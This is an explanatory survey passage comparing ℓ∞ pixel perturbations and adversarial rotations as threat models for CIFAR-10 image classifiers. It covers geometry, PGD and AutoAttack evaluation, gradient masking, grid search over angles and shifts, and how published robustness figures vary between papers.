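# Adversarial rotations and ℓ∞ perturbations as threat models for CIFAR-10 classifiers

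## Two ways to alter an image: small pixel changes and rotation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and even accurate ones mislabel some pictures that look to a person just like pictures they label correctly. Researchers in adversarial robustness study how often this happens when someone alters a picture to cause a mistake.

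An ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") perturbation may change every pixel value, but each only by a very small amount. An adversarial rotation turns the whole image by an angle that makes the classifier err, often with a shift of a few pixels. Neither alters what the image shows, but they change the pixel values in very different ways, and a classifier that resists one does not necessarily resist the other.

### CIFAR-10 and its classifiers

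Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together at the University of Toronto. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes that do not overlap: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Pickup trucks, which might count as either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. Each class has 6,000 images, and the standard split uses 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. According to the dataset archive at the University of California, Irvine, the set dates from 2009 and was first used to evaluate models that generate images. It became widely used for classification later.

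Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. These are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so that 0 means none of a colour and 1 means full intensity. Because the images are so small, even a three-pixel shift moves the picture by about 9% of its width.

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) represents a classifier as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\{1,\dots,k\}$ that maps a list of $n$ numbers to one of $k$ labels. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 3,072 and $k$ is 10. The function depends on many numbers, the weights $w$, which training adjusts to lower a loss $L(w,x,y)$. The loss is high when the classifier gives a poor answer on image $x$ with true label $y$. A trained classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels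 correctly.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

According to Serban and his co-authors, the term "adversarial example" entered the literature around 2014, when researchers found that surprisingly small changes could fool deep networks. Earlier work on fooling simpler programs, such as getting altered messages past spam filters, goes back to 2004. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. This definition doesn't require a small change or even an original image.

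A claim that a classifier is "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. Gilmer et al. break the threat model into several parts. The attacker's goal can be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the network's weights (white-box) to only being able to submit images and see the labels (black-box). The attacker also has a set of permitted actions, and the two threat models compared here differ in which actions they permit. In both, the attacker is given a test image instead of choosing one, and any wrong label counts as success.

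The same paper sharply criticizes how the field had chosen which actions to allow an attacker. Gilmer and his co-authors counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker could only add a perturbation that was small in an ℓp distance, a family that includes ℓ∞. They looked for a real product where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling case. People who stream pirated boxing matches, for instance, crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Such an attacker only needs to preserve the content. Rotation changes an image visibly but preserves its content well. It is also worth studying because a badly held camera can produce it without an attacker.

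### The ℓ∞ ball

The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single one of the 3,072 values. Other members of the family measure size differently: ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ0 counts how many values differ. The ℓ∞ threat model permits every image within a fixed distance ε of the original $x$:

$$\mathbb{B}_\infty(x,\varepsilon)=\{\,x+\Delta:\ \max_i|\Delta_i|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

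The usual ℓ∞ bound on CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or 8/255 ≈ 0.031 when values are scaled to 0–1. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this bound to train and test their networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube centred on the original image, with one dimension for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The attacker can raise or lower each value independently, so the cube has $2^{3072}$ corners, a number with more than 900 digits.

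The bound on pixel changes must be small for the threat model to make sense. Mądry and his co-authors point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey, from which no classifier could recover the label.

### The rotation-translation set

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, define the second threat model in matching notation. Let $T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y)$ be the image $x$ after a rotation by angle θ and then a shift by $\delta_x$ pixels sideways and $\delta_y$ pixels vertically. With $\Theta$ for the largest angle allowed and $D$ for the largest shift allowed in either direction, the attacker may produce

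$$\mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{RT}}(x)=\{\,T(x;\theta,\delta_x,\delta_y):\ -\Theta\le\theta\le\Theta\ \text{ and }\ \max(|\delta_x|,|\delta_y|)\le D\,\}$$

Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly limit rotation to 30° either way and shifts to 3 pixels in each direction. The reasoning is that an object stays recognizable within these limits, as a ship does when tilted by 30°. Setting the shifts to zero leaves pure rotation.

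To see what $T$ does, put the origin at the centre of the picture, so that pixel centres sit at ±0.5, ±1.5 and so on out to ±15.5. Whatever lies at point $s$ in the original moves to

$$p=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}s+\begin{pmatrix}\delta_x\\ \delta_y\end{pmatrix}$$

Software runs this backwards. For each pixel $p$ of the new picture it undoes the shift, undoes the rotation, and reads the original at the resulting point $s$. That point almost never falls on a pixel centre, so the program has to estimate a value there. The usual method is bilinear interpolation, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, also use for a different attack. It takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

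$$x'_p=\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(s)}x_q\,(1-|s_x-q_x|)(1-|s_y-q_y|)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(s)$ is the set of four neighbours, and closer neighbours get more weight. The weights add up to 1, so the brightness of the result stays within the range of the four. Interpolation also blurs the picture slightly.

Some points $s$ fall outside the original frame. Rotating a square image by 10° leaves about 7% of the frame without source pixels, and rotating it by 30° leaves about 15%, all in triangles at the corners. These triangles are usually filled with black, but they can also be filled by mirroring the image around its border. Either way, the original corners leave the frame, so a rotated CIFAR-10 image is not exactly the original photograph at a tilt.

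### How far a 10° turn reaches

A rotation by θ moves a point by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$, where $r$ is its distance from the centre. At the middle of the right-hand edge, $r$ is about 15.5 pixels, so a 10° rotation moves that point by 2 × 15.5 × sin 5° ≈ 2.7 pixels.

In a picture whose upper half is black (0) and lower half is white (1), the last black pixel on the right-hand edge is at (15.5, 0.5). After an anticlockwise rotation of 10°, the program fills that position from the point (15.35, −2.20) in the original, where all four neighbours are white. The value therefore changes from 0 to 1, about 32 times the change of 0.031 that the ℓ∞ threat model allows. This large change does not depend on a lucky placement of the edge. If the white began two rows lower, the interpolation would mix black and white neighbours and give about 0.70, which is still more than twenty times the bound.

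A rotation much smaller than 10° is enough to leave the ball. With the boundary in its original position, the change at that pixel is roughly 15.5 × θ for very small θ in radians, so it passes 8/255 at about 0.12°, a rotation no viewer would notice. Photographs have softer edges than this, so the angle needed is proportionally larger. Where neighbouring rows differ by 0.1 instead of 1, it is a little over 1°.

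### Why neither set contains the other

The example shows that the ball leaves out most rotations. It also contains many images that no rotation or shift can produce. Making the pixels of a plain grey picture alternately 0.03 lighter and 0.03 darker, like a faint chessboard, gives an image inside the ball. Rotating or shifting the grey picture can't produce this pattern, because the grey stays uniform apart from some black at the edges.

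For any image, not just a chessboard, almost all the images in the ℓ∞ ball around it are impossible to produce by rotating and translating it. The rotation-translation set has three adjustable numbers, so it forms at most a three-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Such a surface has zero volume in that space, while the ℓ∞ ball is a solid 3,072-dimensional cube.

With so few controls one might expect the rotation attacker to be the weaker of the two, but the surface stretches a long way. In straight-line distance, the farthest corner of the ℓ∞ cube lies $0.031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$ from the original. Turning the half-black picture by 10° switches about 45 of its 1,024 pixels between black and white, and that alone puts the new picture at a distance of around 11. The ℓ∞ attacker can go a short way in any direction, whereas the rotation attacker has a few long, curved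 paths. (The difference also affects how one searches for the worst case: it is practical to try many combinations of three numbers, but not of 3,072.)

Both sets contain the unaltered image and, for smooth pictures, some very slight rotations. A guarantee for one set covers only the part of the other that overlaps with it. For the half-black picture, a proof that a network gives the right answer everywhere in the ball of radius 8/255 covers rotations only up to about a tenth of a degree. A proof for all rotations up to 30° covers almost none of the ball. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) note in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that defences are typically built for one type of perturbation and offer no guarantee against others.

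The geometry doesn't guarantee that a network robust to one attack will withstand the other, but that doesn't mean the network will fail. A network that had learned to recognise the shape of a ship, for example, might well withstand both attacks, even if its designers had only one in mind. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave this way.

### Training on altered images

The choice of set also enters into training. Mądry and his co-authors put the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. With $\mathcal{A}(x)$ for whichever set of images the attacker may produce from $x$, it reads

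$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)}L(w,x',y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted version of the image with the highest loss, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep that loss low. In practice, the trainer attacks each image in a small batch, updates the weights using the altered images as training data, and repeats with the next batch. If the loss at the true maximum for an image were small, no permitted change could fool the network on that image. But attacks only approximate the maximum, and even the true maximum would give no guarantee outside $\mathcal{A}(x)$.

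Data augmentation is older than adversarial training and takes less computation. The trainer alters each image at random, for instance by rotating it slightly, and trains on the result. This lowers the average loss over alterations rather than the worst loss, and the two can differ a lot. If one permitted rotation in a hundred makes the network misclassify a picture, the average loss barely changes, but an attacker who finds that rotation can fool the network on that picture every time.

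The two methods often appear together. Mądry and his co-authors applied random crops and flips to their CIFAR-10 training images as well as ℓ∞ perturbations, so training included shifted images but no rotated ones.

### Where the rotation threat model came from

Rotation was first studied in this literature as a question of invariance, meaning whether a classifier gives the same answer when the picture moves. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) set out to measure the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label. "Smallest" needs a careful definition because rotations are measured in degrees and shifts in pixels. Comparing the original and transformed images pixel by pixel is also misleading. Once a thin bar no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the measured distance, so a slight shift can score the same as a large shift and rotation together.

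Their answer was to measure along the way. Imagine the picture changing gradually from the original to the transformed version, and add up the small pixel changes as it goes. The length of the shortest such route is the distance $d$. For a classifier $f$ and an image $I$, the invariance score is then

$$\Delta(I;f)=\min_{\tau}\frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(I_\tau)\neq f(I)$$

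where τ is a transformation, $I_\tau$ is the transformed image, $e$ is the transformation that does nothing, and dividing by $\|I\|$ corrects for the overall brightness of the image. The Manitest algorithm works outwards from $e$ over a grid of transformations, nearest first, and stops when the label changes.

They applied it to three small CIFAR-10 networks with one, two and three hidden layers, allowing combinations of shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For images with an average score or lower, a person could hardly tell the fooling version from the original. Adding the third layer cut the test error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score substantially, so a network's accuracy did not reliably indicate its invariance. These networks are very weak by later standards. The grid was also coarse, with 9° between neighbouring angles, so the search may have missed smaller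 fooling rotations.

Fawzi and Frossard also ran an early test of augmentation on handwritten digits. They added randomly transformed copies to the training set, with shifts of up to 3 pixels, rotations of up to 0.2 radians (about 11°) and some rescaling. This raised the invariance score of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier with no built-in tolerance of movement, by around 50%, to above that of a convolutional network trained without such copies.

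*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) replaced the outward search with ManiFool, an algorithm that steps towards the point where the label changes while staying among the transformed versions of the image. Work that circulated from late 2017 and was published in 2019 instead set limits in advance, 30° for rotations and about a tenth of the image's width for shifts, and tested whether any transformation within them fooled the network. This made rotation comparable to the ℓ∞ problem, because both now involved finding the worst case over a set of permitted images.

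The argument for studying rotations was that limits on ℓp distance exclude some changes that people regard as harmless. This was hardly controversial by then. Mądry and his co-authors had already described richer notions of similarity as an important direction for future research. Gilmer and his co-authors observed that, for most images, a shift of one pixel looks subtle to a person but is large in any ℓp distance.

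Xiao and his co-authors started from the same observation and built a rather different attack. Theirs gives every pixel its own displacement, which on CIFAR-10 means 2,048 adjustable numbers (two for each of 1,024 pixels) where rotation and shift have three. In place of hard limits there is a penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{flow}}=\sum_p\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

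Here $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are a pixel's horizontal and vertical displacements, and $\mathcal{N}(p)$ now stands for the pixels adjacent to $p$. The changes can be very hard to see. In a test on larger photographs, people shown an original and its altered version side by side picked the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, where perfect realism would give 50%.

This attack differs from rotation. Shifting the whole picture adds nothing to the penalty, since all pixels move together. A 10° turn adds 2 sin 5° ≈ 0.17 for every pair of adjacent pixels, so the penalty discourages large turns and favors small distortions where they most affect the classifier. Xiao and his co-authors observed that the displacements were concentrated around the edges of objects. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that such attacks tend to rearrange pixels within particular regions instead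 of transforming whole shapes, however heavy the smoothness penalty. Papers often group both kinds of attack under "spatial robustness", but a classifier's score against one is weak evidence of how it would perform against the other.

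## How worst-case accuracy is measured under each threat model

For either threat model, researchers would like to know the share of test images on which no permitted change produces a wrong label. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, that share is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a single fooling version is enough for an image to count as a failure.

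Nobody can test a network on every image in an ℓ∞ ball, or at every angle between −30° and 30°. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for a version of each image that the network misclassifies, and report robust accuracy as the share of images the network still classifies correctly. The reported figure is too high whenever the attack misses a misclassified version that exists, and this has happened often. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that most papers proposing defences are soon shown to be incorrect, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of evaluation.

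### PGD under the ℓ∞ threat model

A CIFAR-10 network computes ten scores, called logits, and answers with the class that has the highest one. To get a loss from the logits $z_1,\dots,z_{10}$, one first converts them to probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class $y$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L=-\log p_y$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is about 0.1 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

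Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search an ℓ∞ ball for a high loss. It relies on the gradient, a list of 3,072 numbers that describe how quickly the loss rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker with white-box access can compute all of them in one backward pass through the network. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Start from a random image in the ball around the original.
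2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Raise each pixel value by a small step α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if its gradient is negative.
4. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the correction in step 4, each round computes

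$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(w,x^t,y))\big)$$

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the worst image in the ℓ∞ ball would be at one of its corners, with every value pushed to its limit in the direction of its gradient, however small that gradient was. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, reaches that corner in a single step of size ε. Real losses are not linear, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a pixel value needs four steps to get from the original to its limit.

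PGD searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, but it can get stuck at a lower local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers, so it hardly mattered which maximum a run reached. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher loss, though they accepted that an isolated higher maximum might exist.

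### When the gradient misleads

PGD fails if the gradient is useless, even when fooling images are close by. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can come from something as trivial as the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the true class has a logit of 200 and the other nine have 0. Each wrong class then has a probability of around $10^{-87}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero and rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. Dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but it gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and each of the others 0.06, so the gradient is no longer zero.

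Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 iterations of PGD with ε = 0.031 on a published CIFAR-10 defence, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack had little effect. Rescaling the logits alone gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

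Other defences interfere with the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. Some put a step in front of the network that has no proper derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. For each problem there was a way round:

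- If a preprocessing step has no derivative but barely changes the image, the attacker can run it as normal and pretend, when computing the gradient, that it does nothing.
- If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
- If a long chain of computations spoils the gradient, the attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient behaves.

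These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. Four of the seven were tested on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.031, and their accuracies fell to between 0% and 9%, not counting the adversarial training that two of them added.

Masking can also be unintentional. Tramèr and Boneh studied a handwritten-digit network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. Its first layer had learned filters that output nothing until a pixel value passes a threshold of about 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in a digit image are exactly 0, so the gradient through these filters is zero. An attacker with an ℓ2 bound can raise a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient doesn't indicate which ones to choose. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 bound, but 14.0% under an attack that used only the network's predicted labels. An attack that is reliable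 under the threat model a network was trained for can therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy under another.

Athalye and his co-authors listed five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images;
- random sampling finds fooling images where gradient steps find none;
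- a larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

The absence of all five signs proves little, because some defences mask gradients without showing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) therefore criticized treating the list as a sufficient test in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four ℓ∞ attacks that needs no tuning by the user. An image counts as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

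Two of the attacks in AutoAttack are versions of PGD with a better rule for the step size. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and the best value varies between networks. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at set points (rounds 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100). It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the rounds since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it resumes from the best image found. This lets it search widely across the ball in early rounds and refine the best image in later ones.

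One of these two versions uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest are 200, 100 and 0, with the true class on top, the loss is −0.5, and dividing all the logits by 100 does not change it. The loss is positive only when the predicted class is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time and tries nine of them, which is every wrong class in CIFAR-10.

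The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, making up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it.

On 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, the best ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD left 54.00% and 48.53% with the same losses. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule did. Croce and Hein also ran the full set of attacks on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two networks, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13.

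Croce and Hein (2020) recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds the true worst case. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate such tailoring. A high AutoAttack score on an unusual defence therefore still needs to be checked with tailored attacks.

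### Searching over angles and shifts

In a rotation and translation attack, the attacker chooses only three numbers, the angle θ and the two shifts. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compares three ways of choosing them within the usual limits of 30° and 3 pixels.

The first carries PGD over to the new setting. Bilinear interpolation makes each pixel of the rotated image $x'$ a function of the angle that one can differentiate (except at isolated points), so the chain rule gives the slope of the loss with respect to the angle:

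$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\sum_p\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\cdot\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial\theta}$$

The attacker starts from a random rotation angle and random horizontal and vertical shifts, then takes 200 small steps, adjusting all three values to increase the classifier's loss. If a step moves a value outside its allowed range, the attacker resets it to the nearest limit.

Worst-of-k needs no gradients. The attacker draws k random combinations of angle and shift, runs the network on each, and keeps the one with the highest loss. Grid search is more thorough because the attacker tries every combination on a fixed grid. Engstrom and his co-authors used 31 angles spaced 2° apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts spaced 1.5 pixels apart. That makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 trials per image, or 7.75 million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set, which is computationally feasible.

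They tried all of these on a standard CIFAR-10 network, trained without any defence:

| Search | Effort per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 92.62% |
| One random rotation and shift | 1 trial | 60.93% |
| Gradient attack | 200 steps | 62.69% |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 trials | 20.13% |
| Grid search | 775 trials | 2.80% |

The grid search shows that the network withstands the worst rotation and shift on fewer than 3% of images. The gradient attack alone would have put that figure at nearly two thirds. Two hundred gradient steps fooled the network slightly less often than one random rotation and shift.

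### Why gradient steps fail on rotations

When random trials beat gradient steps, it is a warning sign of masked gradients, but nobody had altered this network to mask them. Engstrom et al. traced the gradient attack's failure to the shape of the loss surface. They plotted the loss against rotation angle and horizontal shift for a few images and found many peaks, a lot of them low. A gradient search that starts near a low peak climbs it and stops there.

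A network might mislabel an image only when it is rotated between 12° and 15°, while the loss also has a small peak at −5°. A search that starts at −8° and climbs the loss will stop at −5°, where the label is still correct. Real loss surfaces are often like this. When the researchers marked the angles that fooled the network on individual images, they found scattered groups rather than one continuous range.

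An ℓ∞ ball also contains many peaks, but they have similar heights, so reaching any one of them is usually good enough. Engstrom and his co-authors suspected that spatial attacks differ because they have so few dimensions. That seems plausible, because with 3,072 pixel values to adjust, some combination of changes nearly always leads further up, while a search over three numbers soon runs out of upward directions. The finding also casts some doubt on earlier results from ManiFool, which uses gradients to step through the transformations. Engstrom and his co-authors noted that it was unclear how close ManiFool comes to what an exhaustive search would find.

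A grid is the better choice for a rotation and a shift because three numbers are few enough to cover well. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, later found that gradient search was stronger than grid search and needed much less computation, but they were adjusting hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation together. A grid with ten values for each of these needs 100,000 trials per image, whereas their gradient search used five starting points and ten steps for each of the five changes, or 250 steps.

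### What ten random queries imply

Worst-of-10 is a very weak attack. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights, can choose all ten transformations in advance, and needs only the predicted labels to tell whether one worked. AutoAttack's black-box component, by comparison, has a budget of 5,000 queries per image. Worst-of-10 still reduced accuracy from 92.62% to 20.13%, so about 78% of the images the network had labelled correctly were misclassified under at least one of the ten transformations. Keeping the weights of an undefended network secret therefore gives little protection against rotations.

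A single random rotation and shift, of the kind a careless photographer might produce, lowered the network's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. This suggests that rotations could also cause errors with no attacker involved.

Some images are also much easier to fool than others. If every image had the same 60.93% chance of being classified correctly after a random transformation, only 0.7% would be classified correctly after each of ten, but 20.13% were. Engstrom and his co-authors found that most images had only a small number of fooling transformations on the grid, while a significant fraction were fooled by 20% or more of the grid. If a share $q$ of the permitted transformations fools the network, then $k$ random trials all miss with probability $(1-q)^k$. Ten trials miss 11% of the time when $q$ is 20%, but 90% of the time when $q$ is 1%. A grid search can therefore fool images with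 few fooling transformations, which a handful of random trials usually misses.

### What a grid can miss

Grid search comes much closer to the worst case than the other two methods, but it still gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because it tests a finite subset of the permitted transformations. Every failure it finds is real, but an image classified correctly in all 775 trials may still be misclassified under an untested combination, such as a rotation of 7.3° with a shift of 0.6 pixels.

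The gaps between grid points are large enough to matter. An angle halfway between two grid angles is 1° from each, and a 1° rotation moves a point at the middle of the image's edge by 0.27 pixels. For the picture that is half black and half white, this changes the value of a pixel at the boundary by about 0.27, almost nine times the usual ℓ∞ bound. The gaps are larger for shifts, since a permitted shift can be as much as 0.75 pixels from the nearest grid value in each direction.

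The untested angles between grid points hardly matter for the undefended network, because its true worst-case accuracy must lie between 0% and 2.80%. They matter more for a network that scores 60% or 70% on the grid, since a finer grid could lower that score by an unknown amount. Only a certificate can rule that out, because it covers those angles too.

### Cropping and padding

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and his co-authors surrounded each CIFAR-10 image with enough black that no transformation could push any of it out, and trained new networks on these larger images. The standard network's accuracy was 91.81% on clean images and 6.55% under the grid search. Lost content is therefore not the main cause of the failures.

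Testing rotations and shifts separately gives a more detailed picture. With the black surround, accuracy under the worst shift alone was 83.38%, compared with 66.17% for the ordinary network, so cropping may well explain some of the damage from shifts. Under the worst rotation alone, accuracy was 12.44% with the surround and 24.71% without it. Preserving the corners didn't make rotation any less harmful. (These are different networks, so the surround may not be the only reason for the differences.)

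The fill used for the empty corners also affects the measured accuracy. Engstrom and his co-authors used black in most of their experiments but also tried mirrored fill. A network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images with black fill had 59.87% accuracy under the grid when the attack also used black fill, but only 40.55% when it used mirrored fill. A network trained with mirrored fill had 53.95% accuracy under mirrored fill and 41.46% under black. Switching randomly between the two during training gave 52.60% under mirrored fill and 56.95% under black, close to the better result in each case.

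Random transformations would barely have revealed the problem. The network trained with black fill scored 91.09% on random transformations with black fill and 87.67% with mirrored fill, a drop of 3.4 points, compared with 19 in the worst case. Training had evidently taught the network to tolerate black triangles as well as tilted objects. Tramèr and Boneh point out that black fill also makes a transformed CIFAR-10 image easy to detect, so a program could check for the black pixels and send such images to a separate network.

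### Undefended networks in different papers

Published figures for undefended networks vary widely because they depend on so many choices. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 networks with no defence against either attack. Most of these networks are ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, or wide ResNets, which have more filters in each layer.

| Paper | Network | Clean accuracy | Permitted changes | Search | Fill | Accuracy under attack |
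|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | ResNet | 92.62% | ±30°, ±3 pixels | Grid, 31 × 5 × 5 | Black | 2.80% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Same network | 92.62% | ±30° only | Grid, 31 angles | Black | 24.71% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | Wide ResNet | 95.7% | ±30°, ±3 pixels | Grid search as in Engstrom and colleagues, on 1,000 images | Black | 5.9% |
| Rowe and colleagues | Wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) | 93.68% | ±30°, ±3 pixels | Grid, 12 × 5 × 5 | Not given | 25.94% |
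| Hsiung and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 95.2% | ±10° only | 10 gradient steps | Not given | 88.1% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the attacker may also shift the image. Shifts alone leave accuracy at 66.17%, so they are far less harmful than rotations, but combining the two lowers accuracy more than the separate figures suggest. If surviving the worst rotation and surviving the worst shift were independent, about 16% of images would survive both, but only 2.80% survive when the attacker can combine them.

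Tramèr and Boneh's worst-case accuracy of 5.9% is close to Engstrom's 2.80%. Their test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which is too small to explain the difference. Their network was also wider and more accurate, which may explain some of it. Engstrom's paper also reports 8.08% in its table comparing kinds of fill, for a standard network under the black-fill grid with the same clean accuracy of 92.62% and supposedly the same setup. That 5-point gap is unexplained, so small differences between papers deserve little weight.

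The result from Rowe and colleagues is harder to explain. They allowed the same rotations and shifts but measured a worst-case accuracy of 25.94%, about nine times Engstrom's figure. Their grid was coarser, with angles about 5.5° apart and 300 trials instead of 775. But ten random trials reduced the accuracy of Engstrom's network to 20.13%, so the coarser grid is unlikely to be the main reason. Network width is also unlikely to be the main reason, since Tramèr and Boneh's wide ResNet scored 5.9%. A different fill could have contributed, but changing from black to mirrored fill lowered the accuracy of Engstrom's standard network only from 8.08% to 5.37%. Differences in training or attack code remain possible explanations. None of the known differences explains the 23-point gap, so comparing a defence from one of these papers with a baseline from the other would be unwise.

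Hsiung and his co-authors report 88.1% accuracy under rotation alone (87.4% for a wide ResNet), while Engstrom reports 24.71%. Hsiung's attack covered only a third of Engstrom's range of angles and searched it with gradient steps, which did badly in Engstrom's comparison. Either choice would raise the measured accuracy. The narrower range probably accounts for a good part of the gap, since a CIFAR-10 image turned by less than 10° looks much more like the training images than one turned by 30°. The effect of the weaker search is unknown, but measuring it would take little computation. Testing the same network at 21 angles, one degree apart, would take about twice as many trials as Hsiung's attack took steps.

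## Testing networks trained for one attack against the other

Three teams have tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to the other. Each trained CIFAR-10 networks against one attack, then ran the other attack on those networks and on an undefended one. Comparing figures between papers is risky, but within one paper researchers usually run the same attack on every network.

All three teams allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and searched them with a grid. Engstrom and colleagues tested an ℓ∞-trained network against rotations and shifts, but not the reverse. They took the narrow ResNet from their other experiments and trained a second copy against ℓ∞ perturbations, following Mądry and colleagues, whose bound was 8/255. They also measured rotations and shifts separately, so theirs is the only one of the three studies with a figure for rotation alone.

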